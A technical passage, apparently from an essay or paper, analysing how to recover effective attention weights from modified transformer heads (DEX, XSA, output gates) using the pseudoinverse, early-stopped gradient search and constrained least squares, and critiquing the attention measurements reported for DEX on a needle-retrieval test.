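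On XSA, the converged search is more accurate than the pseudoinverse. It gives the diagonal weight the right sign, and every cell is off by 0.2 instead of 0.4. The error is smaller because the search loses only the null-space part of the change from the softmax row, which here is smaller than the null-space part of the exact row that the pseudoinverse loses.

For a gate, which method is more accurate depends on the gate's value g. The pseudoinverse's error is proportional to g and the search's to 1 − g, so their errors are equal at g = 0.5. The search is better for gates that are nearly open, and the pseudoinverse is better for gates that are nearly closed, like the average of 0.172 that Qiu and colleagues measured. A gate of zero switches the head off, but the search would still end at (0.2, 0.2, −0.2).

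In the DEX row, the pseudoinverse gives the second token a negative weight and the converged search gives it a positive one, though the output is the same. Kong and colleagues designed DEX to imitate negative attention, but a negative weight in a recovered map is weak evidence that DEX does so unless both methods find it.

### What 100 steps leave undone

Multiplying the update by V shows what happens to the output error. Along a channel direction with singular value σ, each step multiplies the error by $1-0.002\,\sigma^2$. After t steps, the fraction left is

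$$(1-0.002\,\sigma^2)^t .$$

The squared singular values in the example are 3 and 1. After 100 steps, 55% of the error remains along the strong diagonal and 82% along the weak one. For the deleted channel, the row has reached only (0.508, 0.217, 0.125). Its output is (0.632, 0.342) instead of (0.7, 0), so about 70% of the error remains. The XSA row is just as misleading because the weight that should be −0.4 is still slightly positive.

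A real head has more tokens and so larger singular values. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors within a head have nearly the same length, apart from the first token's, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The next table assumes a head with 128 channels, value vectors of length 1 and equal singular values.

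| Tokens | σ² in each direction | Output error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 67% of the original |
| 1,024 | 8 | 20% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 0.1% |
| 32,768 | 256 | practically none |
| 131,072 | 1,024 | about 110 times the original |

Doubling the length of the value vectors has the same effect as quadrupling the number of tokens. A fixed learning rate can therefore be too small for one head and too large for another on the same text. σ² must be between about 23 and 977 for the error to fall below 1% within 100 steps.

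Treating the singular values as equal is a fair first approximation. In one layer of Mistral-7B, Krishnan and Schulz needed 126 of the 128 channel directions to reproduce the values to within 10%. But the differences between singular values matter if the search stops before it converges. In the Qwen3 heads that *SD-Cache* measured, σ² was about six times larger in the strong directions than in the weak ones. If 100 steps removed 80% of the error in a typical strong direction, they would remove only about 24% in a typical weak one.

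The error grows with every step once σ² exceeds 1,000. This is more likely because value vectors within a text tend to share a strong direction. With value vectors of length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.1, the search would diverge beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. Divergence is easy to notice because the weights soon become extremely large. A search that stops too early is harder to spot because it returns something close to the softmax map.

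All these figures assume that the loss is the sum of the squared errors, as Kong and colleagues write it. PyTorch's squared-error loss takes the mean by default, which would divide every step by 131,072 for 1,024 tokens and 128 channels. After 100 steps, the map would still be practically identical to A, regardless of how DEX had changed the attention output.

### Stopping early works like a penalty

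Mathematicians know this procedure as Landweber iteration, after Louis Landweber, who proposed it in 1951 for equations whose direct solution is unstable. Clason's lecture notes, *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), derive the filter

$$\varphi_m(\lambda) = \frac{1-(1-\omega\lambda)^m}{\lambda},$$

where m is the number of steps, λ is a squared singular value and ω is twice the learning rate, here 0.002. The pseudoinverse would use 1/λ instead. The numerator is the fraction of the error that the search has removed, and it approaches 1 more slowly in weak directions.

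Clason requires ω to be below $1/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. At Kong's learning rate, $\sigma_1^2$ must therefore be below 500. *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026) gives the wider limit of $2/\sigma_1^2$, which produces the 1,000 above. Between the two limits, each step overshoots the target along the strongest direction but still ends up closer to it.

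Clason starts the iteration at zero. *The general regularisation scheme applied to conditional density estimation* (2026) gives the formula for other starting points. The result is a mixture of the starting point and the solution, with separate proportions for each direction. A DEX map after 100 steps is such a mixture, nearly converged in strong directions, still mostly softmax attention in weak ones, and entirely softmax attention in the null space.

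Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as penalising movement away from A. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that, for sufficiently small steps, each iterate exactly solves a least-squares problem with a quadratic penalty that is heavier in weaker directions. In the three-token example, the penalty after 100 steps is 3.6 along the strong diagonal and 4.5 along the weak one.

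Ali and colleagues also match early stopping with ridge regression, which penalises all directions equally. By their rule, 100 steps at this learning rate correspond to a ridge penalty of 5, or five times the deliberately heavy one in the previous section. That penalty would remove 38% of the error along the strong diagonal and 17% along the weak one, compared with 45% and 18% for the search. (They also prove that early stopping has at most 1.69 times the statistical risk of the matching ridge regression. That result is about estimating unknown coefficients from noisy data, so it doesn't tell us how good an attention map is.)

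A penalty of this kind can help when two tokens have nearly identical values. In the earlier example, the values are (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), the softmax weights are (1, 0), and the output moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01). The weights that reproduce the new output exactly are (−9, 10). Discarding the weak direction gave roughly (0.5, 0.5), which splits the first token's weight for no good reason. The search arguably gives the most sensible map of the three. After 100 steps, its weights are still (1, 0) to five decimal places, with an output error of 0.01.

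Whether to stop early should depend on the remaining error rather than a fixed number of steps. The usual rule is the discrepancy principle, which stops the search once the output error falls to about the size of the noise in the data. Clason recommends a threshold between one and two times the noise level. A higher threshold is sure to stop the search too soon. If the search continues for too long with noisy data, the solution can get worse again. *EarlyStopping* (2025), a Python package, covers the rule for Landweber iteration. The iteration starts at zero, so an analyst could use it to find the change X − A with O' − O as the target.

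Here the noise is mostly rounding. If the model runs in bfloat16, the output (0.7, 0) is uncertain by about 0.003. The search would need around 2,400 steps to get that close.

### How much the reported agreement shows

Kong and colleagues write that they "confirmed strong agreement" between the two methods. They give no correlation, distance or other figure, and do not say how many heads or texts they compared.

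If the search converges, its map differs from the pseudoinverse's by $A - AVV^{+}$. This difference contains the softmax weights and the values but not $W_D$, so whether the two maps agree does not depend on DEX. They agree when the null-space part of ordinary attention is small, as it is in short texts whose value vectors are independent. In long texts it is usually large, so the maps are unlikely to agree cell by cell. For example, when a 128-channel head attends to one of 1,024 tokens, the pseudoinverse keeps an eighth of that weight on average, while the search starts with all of it.

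Stopping the search early cannot close the gap, because the unfinished part of the search is at right angles to the null-space part and their squared lengths add. In the deleted-channel example, the distance between the two rows is 0.35 at convergence and 0.47 after 100 steps.

There are several less demanding ways for the report to be true:

- The comparison may have used correlations. In the deleted-channel example, the two converged rows have a correlation of 0.81, although the third token's weight is seven times larger in one than in the other.
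- Some searches may not have started at A, which Kong and colleagues give only as an example of a starting point. From zero, the search converges to the pseudoinverse solution, so agreement is guaranteed.
- They may have compared changes instead of maps. Measured from the right baselines, the changes are identical at convergence.

The last two would be useful tests of the code, but they couldn't show that either map is right, because both methods solve the same equation. It would be more informative to report the relative distance between the maps for different text lengths and the output error remaining after the search. Without these figures, the agreement is little extra evidence for the pseudoinverse maps.

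### Starting points, step sizes and penalties

The search doesn't change the null-space part of its starting point, so the result depends on where it starts. With the second channel deleted, a search from zero ends at (0.467, −0.233, 0.233), one from uniform weights at (0.578, −0.122, 0.122), and one from A at (0.667, −0.033, 0.033). A random start would leave a random pattern in the map, however many steps the search took. If part of the change has an exact formula, it makes sense to apply that formula first. For a gate with one value per head, starting at $g_i a_{ij}$ gives zero error immediately.

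The step size affects only the speed, provided the search converges. The best fixed learning rate is $1/(\sigma_{\max}^2+\sigma_{\min}^2)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest nonzero singular values. In the example this is 0.25, which halves the error at every step, so eight steps replace 2,400. Conjugate gradients, which Clason mentions as a popular alternative, would need only two steps.

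Replacing gradient descent with another optimiser can change the answer. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights, even the step size can affect which exact solution the search reaches. Adam, the default choice in much of deep learning, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its corrections no longer have the form $cV^\top$ and can add a null-space part.

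Even a small penalty on the squared length of the weights makes the solution unique. The starting point then no longer matters, and with enough steps the search moves towards the pseudoinverse solution. An analyst who wants to stay close to the softmax map should penalise $\lVert X-A\rVert^2$ instead.

With any of these squared penalties, the search is hard to justify because it needs much more computation than the formula. *The general regularisation scheme applied to conditional density estimation* recommends Landweber iteration because it replaces matrix inversion with multiplication, but the matrix to invert here has only 128 rows and columns. Each step needs two products as large as the one that forms $O'V^{+}$, so 100 steps take about 200 times as much computation as the formula. Anyone who wants the map closest to A can compute $A+(O'-O)V^{+}$ directly.

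Optimisation is more useful when no such formula exists, such as when searching for *sparse* changes, which alter as few cells as possible. Among all rows that reproduce the XSA output, the one with the smallest sum of absolute changes from A is (0.5, 0.3, −0.4), the exact answer, which both other methods miss. This search always recovers a change to a single token's weight if every other value vector's component along that token's value vector is shorter than that vector itself. When value vectors have nearly equal lengths, this condition fails mainly for tokens whose value vectors are almost the same as another token's. It may also fail for an attention sink, whose value vector is often very short.

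The same rule fails on the gate of 0.5, where it gives (0.4, 0.3, −0.05), including a negative weight that the gate did not create. Sparse changes are a good assumption for XSA, which alters one cell per row, but there is no obvious reason to expect them from DEX, which applies the same matrix to every output.

A non-linear change does not necessarily require optimisation, because an analyst can record the output O' of any function, and XV ≈ O' is still linear in X. The formula stops working only if the comparison between XV and O' is non-linear. For instance, an architecture might rescale each head's output to a fixed length, and the analyst might want weights that match the output after rescaling. Any positive multiple of a solution would then fit equally well, so the result would depend even more on where the optimisation starts.

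The other common reason to optimise is to constrain the weights, which can also change the solution found. An easy way to keep weights non-negative is to write each one as the square of another number and search over those numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that gradient descent can then reach a different exact solution, even though the loss for any given set of weights is the same.

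## Requiring the weights to be causal, non-negative and to sum to one

In a causal model, attention weights on later tokens are zero, no weight is negative, and each row sums to one. As published, neither of Kong and colleagues' methods enforces any of these properties. Both minimise the reconstruction error over all possible rows, although the gradient search starts from a row that has all three properties.

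An analyst can add each property as a constraint. Causality is worth enforcing because later tokens cannot affect the output. Forcing the weights to be non-negative or to sum to one is usually a mistake, because gates and XSA break these properties and the constrained map would not show it.

### No weight on later tokens

Suppose the second token in the example attends to the first two tokens with weights (0.6, 0.4), so its output is also (0.6, 0.4). Even if the architecture does not change this output, the pseudoinverse gives the row (0.267, 0.067, 0.333). The largest weight is on the third token, which the second token cannot attend to.

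This happens because the formula uses all three value vectors. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) writes a head's output as a sum over only the positions that the token can access, and the same restriction works for recovery. For token i, the analyst keeps the first i value vectors, $V_i$, and computes

$$x_i = o'_i\,V_i^{+}.$$

For the second token, this returns the weights (0.6, 0.4). Deleting the third weight from the unrestricted row would not work, because the remaining weights give the output (0.267, 0.067).

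The misplaced weight can be large in long texts. For example, a token halfway through a 1,024-token text might attend only to itself in an unmodified head with 128 channels. If the earlier and later value vectors are broadly alike, the squares of the recovered weights on later tokens add up to about 3.5 times the square of the token's recovered weight on itself.

The gradient search has a milder version of the problem. It leaves an unmodified row intact, but when it corrects a modified row, it also changes the weights on later tokens. With the second channel deleted, the second token's row converges to (0.733, 0.133, −0.133). Setting the gradient to zero for later tokens prevents this.

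The restriction also reveals errors that are not visible with the full V. The next table shows the earlier DEX change, which subtracts half of the first channel from the second, applied to all three tokens.

| Token | Modified output | Fit on all values | Fit on visible values | Error of the second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −0.5) | (0.833, −0.667, 0.167) | (1) | 0.5 |
| Second | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.367, −0.133, 0.233) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0 |
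| Third | (0.7, 0.15) | (0.417, −0.133, 0.283) | (0.417, −0.133, 0.283) | 0 |

The first token can use only its own value, (1, 0), and no multiple of it equals (1, −0.5). The unrestricted fit is exact only because it uses the values of two later tokens, which had no part in the computation. In a head with 128 channels, the first 127 tokens of a text of any length may have no exact solution.

As in short texts, early rows have unique weights if their value vectors are independent. Rows near position 128, where there are about as many visible tokens as channels, are the least stable. Every long text has such rows, so an analyst who fits row by row may need to regularise them even if the full V is well-conditioned.

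Row-by-row fitting need not cost much more, because each new token only adds one simple term to $V_i^\top V_i$. The last token sees the whole text, so its row stays the same. (In BERT, which has no causal mask, every row should use the full V.)

### Fixing the sum of a row

A sum constraint is easy to add because it is one more linear equation. The analyst appends a column of ones to V and the required total s to the output:

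$$x = (o',\,s)\,[V,\mathbf 1]^{+}.$$

With the second channel deleted and s = 1, the third token's row becomes (1.0, 0.3, −0.3), which still reproduces (0.7, 0) exactly. If a gate of 0.5 halves the output instead, the constrained row is (0.75, 0.65, −0.4). The gate halved all three weights, but in the recovered row two of them rise and the third turns negative.

The problem is choosing the row sum, s. With s = 0.5, the formula returns the gate's exact weights, (0.25, 0.15, 0.1). With s = 0.4, the correct row sum for XSA, it returns (0.5, 0.3, −0.4). The row sum therefore reflects what the architecture did, and setting it to one discards that information. For DEX, no general formula gives the correct row sum, so there is no particular reason to set it to one.

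In a long text, the constraint usually distorts individual cells less, because the formula spreads the missing total over thousands of them. But each row still sums to one, which makes a nearly closed gate look fully open.

### Non-negative weights and the convex hull

Requiring only non-negative weights gives (0.7, 0, 0) for the deleted channel, which is again exact. Also requiring the weights to sum to one gives (0.85, 0.15, 0). The output of this row is then (0.85, 0.15), about 0.21 from the target.

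No row with both properties can do better. Such a row produces a weighted average of the value vectors, and the set of all these averages is their *convex hull*. In the example, the hull is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The original output, (0.7, 0.5), lies inside the triangle, but (0.7, 0) lies outside, and the nearest point in the triangle is on the edge between the first two corners. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes ordinary attention as interpolation because its output always lies within the convex hull of the values.

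The constraints affect the four changes to the third token's output differently. Where several non-negative rows fit equally well, the table gives the shortest.

| Change | Modified output | Sum of one | Non-negative | Both | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate of 0.5 | (0.35, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.65, −0.4) | (0.15, 0.05, 0.2) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.28 |
| XSA | (0.1, −0.1) | (1.1, 0.9, −1) | (0.1, 0, 0), error 0.1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.71 |
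| Second channel deleted | (0.7, 0) | (1, 0.3, −0.3) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.85, 0.15, 0) | 0.21 |
| DEX | (0.7, 0.15) | (0.85, 0.3, −0.15) | (0.55, 0, 0.15) | (0.775, 0.225, 0) | 0.11 |

With both constraints, all four changes appear to move all of the third token's weight to the other two. A gate of zero, which switches the head off, would give weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Output gates are meant to remove these constraints. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (Liu, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a sigmoid gate to the attention output of a model for molecules and other graphs, so that a head can output almost nothing when nothing is relevant. After 16 layers, the gated model retained 73% of the initial diversity of its representations, compared with 51% without the gate. A map that forces the gated weights to sum to one again would hide where the gate had reduced a head's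 output.

A softmax head can output zero even when the relevant value vectors are nonzero, because values that point in opposite directions can cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that those vectors must be zero. Cancellation also means that a constrained fit can reproduce the output exactly and still be misleading. Suppose two tokens have the one-channel values 1 and −1 and softmax weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 0.8. A gate of 0.5 reduces it to 0.4. The only non-negative weights that sum to one and give 0.4 are 0.7 and 0.3, which appear to show attention moving to the second token, although the gate reduced that token's weight from 0.1 to 0.05.

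### Solving the constrained problem

Solvers for these problems are standard in analysing satellite and aerial images, where a pixel's spectrum is a mixture of the spectra of several materials. *Minerals detection for hyperspectral images using adapted linear unmixing* (2014) lists non-negative least squares, sum-to-one least squares and fully constrained least squares, which imposes both conditions. The last is a convex quadratic programme (*A Tractable Two-Step Linear Mixing Model Solved with Second-Order Optimization*, 2025), so general-purpose solvers can handle it. In imaging, the constraints are physical facts, because a material cannot cover −30% of a pixel, but no such fact applies to an attention head after its output has changed.

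Foix-Colonier and Bourguignon (2025), in *An active-set algorithm for spectral unmixing*, describe a solver that decides step by step which weights should be zero. For the deleted channel, starting from the softmax row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it would work as follows:

1. Ignore the sign constraint and find the best row that sums to one. This is (1.0, 0.3, −0.3), which has a negative third weight.
2. Move from the current row towards that solution until a weight reaches zero. This happens at (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the solver fixes the third weight at zero.
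3. Find the best row for the remaining two tokens, which is (0.85, 0.15, 0).
4. Check whether giving the third token some weight would reduce the error. It would increase it, so the solver stops.

The method assumes that the value vectors of tokens with nonzero weights are independent. In a long text, it therefore cannot start from a full softmax row and has to start with a few tokens, adding others as needed.

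Foix-Colonier and Bourguignon observe that the solutions tend to be sparse. This is misleading for attention, because a map with a few dark cells looks like a focused head. If the modified output lies outside the hull, the nearest point is on the hull's surface, and in a head with 128 channels such a point generally mixes at most 128 values. All other tokens get a weight of exactly zero, even if the softmax spread its weight evenly over 32,000 tokens.

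When there are many exact solutions, the result can depend on the solver. Lawson and Hanson's classic 1974 algorithm for non-negative least squares starts with all weights at zero and adds tokens one at a time. For the gate of 0.5, it stops at (0.1, 0, 0.25), which reproduces the output but gives the second token zero weight, whereas the exact formula gives it 0.15. A small penalty on the squared weights would move the result close to the shortest non-negative row, (0.15, 0.05, 0.2), which also differs from the gate's true row.

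### Clipping negative weights afterwards

A faster approach is to solve without constraints and then replace negative weights with zero. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), on shrinking the store of keys and values that a language model keeps, uses the result as the starting point for a non-negative fit. One version of the method skips the fit, because the unconstrained solution rarely contains negative weights. Negative weights are common in recovered attention, however. Clipping the pseudoinverse row for the deleted channel gives (0.467, 0, 0.233), whose output is (0.7, 0.233). The second channel should be zero but is a third as strong as the first, although the weights (0.7, 0, 0) would have fitted exactly.

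Some analysts also rescale the clipped row. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) derives signed weights for RWKV-6, a recurrent language model, and calls the negative ones inhibitory. To make the result comparable with softmax attention, it then sets the negative weights to zero, which removes the inhibition, and divides each row by its sum.

For XSA, clipping and rescaling the exact row (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) gives (0.625, 0.375, 0). When He and colleagues edited a pretrained model, this pattern did the most damage, far more than XSA itself. The clipped map therefore describes a head that would behave very differently from the actual XSA head.

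### Naim and Asher's efficient attention

Naim and Asher wanted a unique pattern for ordinary heads that would still be a probability distribution. They object that null-space-free attention can contain negative weights and need not sum to one. Their "efficient attention" adds a column of ones to the values before removing the null space:

$$A_{\text{eff}} = A\,[V,\mathbf 1]\,[V,\mathbf 1]^{+}.$$

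The projection preserves the output and the sum of each row. It gives the same result for any two softmax patterns that have the same output, so it resolves the ambiguity.

Efficient attention leaves the weights unchanged in the three-token example, because fixing their sum makes them unique. It changes them in the earlier four-token example, where the fourth token has the value (0, 0) and attends with weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The efficient row is (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25), while the null-space-free row is (0.267, 0.067, 0.333, 0). The fourth token's value contributes nothing to the output, but efficient attention still gives the token a quarter of the weight because the row must sum to one.

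Brunner and colleagues considered the same augmented matrix in 2019 but decided against it for a similar reason. With the sum constraint, the recovered row can still contain a part that has no effect on the output, and they found it unclear how to interpret such a row.

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative. A small counterexample refutes this. Take three tokens with the one-channel values 0, 1 and 2, and softmax weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The only direction that changes neither the output nor the sum is (1, −2, 1). Removing the part of the weights along it gives

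$$(0.98,\ 0.01,\ 0.01) - \frac{0.97}{6}\,(1,-2,1) \approx (0.818,\ 0.333,\ -0.152).$$

The output is still 0.03 and the sum is still one, but the third weight is negative.

The proof is by induction on the number of tokens. It works for two tokens, where the projection either leaves the weights alone or, if the values are equal, makes both weights 0.5. The step to more tokens fails because Naim and Asher write the last weight in terms of the others and then apply the result for fewer tokens to the remaining weights. That result doesn't cover them, since they no longer sum to one. In the counterexample, the first two weights sum to 1.152.

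Negative weights are also common. If a head with 128 channels attends to only one of 1,024 tokens and the values are random, about 47% of the weights in its efficient row are negative. Uniform attention avoids this because the projection leaves it unchanged.

Naim and Asher used the older kind of model from the dispute over attention as explanation, with an attention layer between a recurrent or simple feed-forward encoder and a decoder. They used four text-classification datasets with 357 to 4,356 test texts each. In the first experiment, they replaced the attention weights with efficient ones and compared the predictions. The typical difference was 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to limited precision. The projection should preserve the attention output exactly, and the difference seems too large for rounding error, so something in the computation was probably unstable.

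In their second experiment, Naim and Asher used pairs of attention patterns trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure to give similar predictions. They report negligible differences between the efficient versions of the paired patterns, but the differences are 0.15 to 0.70 by one of their own distance measures, depending on the dataset. There was no reason to expect the efficient versions to match, because efficient attention is the same for patterns with the same attention *output*, and a decoder can turn different outputs into the same prediction.

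The third experiment replaced every weight a with 1 − a, and the predictions changed. For a text of 100 tokens, the new weights sum to 99 instead of 1. The attention output is then the sum of all the value vectors minus the original output, so a change in the prediction is little evidence about efficient attention in particular.

None of this affects the projection with a fixed sum, which is the useful part of the proposal. But an analyst who needs non-negative weights has to impose that condition separately. If a modified output lies outside the convex hull of the value vectors, no such weights can reproduce it exactly.

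### What a negative weight means

Naim and Asher avoid negative weights because such weights make mixtures "difficult if not impossible to interpret". This is right if weights are shares, since a reader can't make sense of a token that receives −30% of the attention. The positive weights also stop being meaningful as percentages, because they can add up to more than 100%.

A negative weight does, however, have a clear arithmetic meaning. The diagonal weight of −0.4 in the XSA example means that the output contains the token's value vector multiplied by −0.4. Kong and colleagues interpret negative scores in Differential Transformer as marking tokens as irrelevant, such as the non-literal expression in a sarcastic sentence. "Irrelevant" is not quite the right word, since a weight of zero would be enough to ignore a token. A negative weight subtracts the token's content, which could help the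 model rule out an answer that the token suggests. Kong and colleagues add that signed scores leave less filtering of unwanted information to the value and output matrices.

Brunner and colleagues thought that the signs might carry useful information and that attention may not need the probability constraints. Two of them, Richter and Wattenhofer, later replaced the softmax with a normalisation that allows negative weights in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020). They prove that no convex combination can compute exclusive-or, which asks whether two bits differ. If each token's value vector depends only on its bit, weights that sum to one return that vector whenever the two bits are equal. The answer must be the same for two zeros and two ones, so both bits must have the same value vector, and every mixture of them is then identical too. Weights of 1 and −1 solve the problem,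 because equal values cancel and different ones do not. The argument relies on the weights summing to one, not on their being non-negative.

Richter and Wattenhofer also trained more than 25,000 small models on synthetic tasks, and those without the constraints learned under a wider range of settings. Later papers also treat the constraints as optional. *ZeroS* (2026) uses weights that sum to zero and argues that making softmax weights sum to one mainly keeps the size of the output stable. *XCTFormer* (2026), a model for time series, performed about 1.3% worse with its negative weights clipped to zero. Bao and colleagues go furthest by treating signed least-squares weights as the exact way to retrieve stored information and softmax attention as a smoothed approximation.

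These models use signed weights in their computation. Negative recovered weights are harder to interpret, because another row with no negative weights may give the same output, as in the DEX example. The evidence that signed attention is useful therefore supports allowing negative weights in the recovered rows, but it doesn't show that a particular negative weight is real.

Non-negative least squares can help here as a test of whether negative weights are necessary, rather than as a way to draw the map. If an unconstrained fit is exact but the best non-negative fit leaves an error, every exact pattern must contain at least one negative weight. In the example, XSA meets both conditions, with an error of 0.1 in the non-negative fit, but DEX and the deleted channel do not. The test does not identify which token has the negative weight. It also loses power in long texts, because non-negative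 weights can produce any output once the value vectors surround the origin. For random vectors with no preferred direction, this becomes more likely than not when there are more than twice as many tokens as channels. Real value vectors tend to point in similar directions, so the test may remain useful for somewhat longer texts.

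## What the DEX measurements show

Kong and colleagues used the pseudoinverse to measure how DEX changes attention in a retrieval test. With DEX, Llama-3.2-3B found more of the answers, and the recovered attention on the answer roughly tripled. They conclude that DEX cancels attention noise. The gain in accuracy looks real, but the recovered attention could have risen for several other reasons, and the published comparison does not distinguish between them.

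### Finding one needle among eight

The test follows *Differential Transformer* (2024), which introduced that architecture. Kong and colleagues hid eight "needles" in a long text, each a short sentence that assigns a magic number to a city, and asked the model for one city's number. They placed the needle with the answer at the start of the text, at the end, or 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, and ran 20 samples for each combination of position and text length.

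Average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.3%. Results for each combination of depth and length are noisy because they rest on 20 samples, so a single answer changes them by five percentage points. The averages are more reliable, since even with only four text lengths, each average would cover 400 answers and the 11.4-point gap would be more than three standard errors.

It is less clear how much of the gain is due to DEX itself. The model with DEX had extra training in contexts of 32,000 tokens, which might improve retrieval on its own. On other benchmarks, Kong and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning Llama on the same data without DEX, but they report no such control for the needle test.

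The closest test with a control is in-context learning, where the model classifies a text after seeing up to 2,000 labelled examples. On three datasets, DEX raised average accuracy by 3.0, 2.9 and 0.7 points, while LoRA, the control, raised it by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. This suggests extra training explains only part of the benefit. However, every score for the original model, LoRA and DEX is a multiple of 1/45, as if each were calculated from 45 answers. DEX's two larger gains would then each amount to eight more correct answers out of 270.

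### Attention on the answer

Kong and colleagues also measured how much effective attention fell on the answer. The table adds figures from *Differential Transformer*, which compared two models trained from scratch and measured attention on both the answer and the irrelevant text, or "noise".

| Position of the answer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, attention on answer | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
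| Llama-3B with DEX, attention on answer | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Standard transformer, attention on answer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Differential Transformer, attention on answer | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Standard transformer, attention on noise | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Differential Transformer, attention on noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

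From the first two rows, Kong and colleagues conclude that DEX "effectively transfers the core capability of DIFF attention: attention noise canceling".

This could be right. $W_D$ acts on channels regardless of which token the content came from, but it could suppress the filler text if filler and needles mostly use different channels. That would increase the answer's share of the output and its recovered weight.

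The increase is oddly regular, though. Allowing for rounding, all five DEX figures could be the Llama figures multiplied by the same number, about 3.2 or 3.3. In the Differential Transformer comparison, the ratio varies from about 4 to about 10. A change of scale would produce a constant ratio, for instance if the two rows of the table were normalised differently. A real improvement could also produce one, since a needle has much the same content wherever it is placed.

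### Other changes in the trained model

DEX training also updates the key and value matrices, and new keys change the softmax weights. The queries also change, even with frozen query matrices, because each layer receives different inputs from the layers below. Ordinary attention may therefore have shifted towards the answer, with $W_D$ adding little. New value vectors can change the recovered weights even if the softmax weights stay the same.

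Only half the heads in each layer have a $W_D$, and Kong and colleagues do not say which heads or layers the table covers. If the table averages over all heads, and the unmodified heads stayed at 0.06, the modified heads would have to reach about 0.32. If it covers only the modified heads, the Llama row should come from the same heads. By default, these are the heads that spread their attention most widely, so they probably put less attention than average on the answer to begin with.

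In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads share each set of keys and values, so training can change the softmax pattern of a head that has no $W_D$ of its own. The unmodified heads are therefore not an untouched control group.

### Was the Llama row reconstructed too?

The table's caption labels both rows as effective attention, but the description of the method covers only heads with DEX. Kong and colleagues do not say whether they also applied the pseudoinverse to the original Llama. If they used its softmax weights instead, the rows are not comparable, because the pseudoinverse changes the weights even in an unmodified head. If the answer were the third token in the three-token example, the attention it receives would seem to double only because the two rows were computed differently.

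In a long text, the pseudoinverse usually has the opposite effect. Llama-3.2-3B has 128 channels per head, so the average leverage in a text of 8,000 tokens is 128/8,000, or 0.016. If an unmodified head put all its weight on one answer token with average leverage, the recovered weight on that token would be only 0.016. The Llama row averages 0.06, even though most heads surely put far less than all their weight on the answer.

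Several explanations are possible. The answer's value vectors may be very different from those of the surrounding text, which would give them high leverage. The texts may have been much shorter, or Kong and colleagues may have rescaled the rows. Or the Llama row may contain softmax weights, which would fit the 0.03 to 0.09 that *Differential Transformer* reports for a standard transformer. That would not explain the DEX row, which came from the pseudoinverse and is even higher.

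### Normalising a row with negative weights

The comparison also depends on whether and how Kong and colleagues normalised the recovered rows. *Differential Transformer* reports "normalized attention scores", and *Integral Transformer* (2025) normalises signed weights before computing how spread out they are. Kong and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled them for a similar measurement on Differential Transformer, but they don't say what they did for the needle test.

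There are several reasonable ways to do it, and they give different answers. For the DEX change in the three-token example, the pseudoinverse row is (0.417, −0.133, 0.283). The first token's weight is then:

- 0.42 without normalisation
- 0.50 after dividing by the sum of absolute weights
- 0.60 after setting the negative weight to zero and rescaling the rest
- 0.74 after dividing by the ordinary sum

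Normalising matters less in Differential Transformer, which rescales each head's output to a standard size after the subtraction. Multiplying a row of weights by three therefore barely affects the model. DEX has no such step, so the size of the row affects the head's output, and normalising discards that size.

The attention sink could make the problem worse. Suppose a head puts 70% of its softmax weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. The pseudoinverse removes nearly all of that weight. If the projection left the other weights unchanged and the analyst rescaled them to sum to one, each would grow by a factor of 3.3. The row would then show the same increase over the original softmax row as Kong's table, even with $W_D$ switched off. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published description does not rule it out.

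### More attention on the answer is not less noise

Kong and colleagues report no figures for attention on noise, so the table does not show whether a head filters out irrelevant text or amplifies everything. Their analysis suggests that both kinds of head exist. In some heads, the term that DEX subtracts points against the original output, so subtracting it strengthens the output, while in others it points the same way and subtracting it weakens the output. Amplification alone probably does not explain the whole increase, because the subtracted term would have to be more than twice as long as the output itself.

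Adding up signed weights on the irrelevant text would not show how much that text affects the output, because positive and negative weights cancel. Two filler tokens with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero, but they still affect the output unless their value vectors are the same. The very low noise figures for Differential Transformer may also reflect this cancellation if they are signed sums, since that model has many negative weights. A useful noise measure would therefore include the sum of absolute weights as well.

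The other seven needles are a particular problem for the pseudoinverse because they have the same form as the answer, so their value vectors, and therefore their recovered weights, are probably similar. A high recovered weight on the answer may show only that needles stand out from the filler, but the test requires the model to pick the right needle out of eight. Reporting the average weight on the wrong needles alongside the weight on the right one would show whether the recovered pattern reflects that choice.

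### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Let $A_0$ and $V_0$ be a head's softmax weights and values in the original Llama, and let A, V, O and O' belong to the same head after DEX training. If both models go through the pseudoinverse, the change in effective attention splits exactly into two parts:

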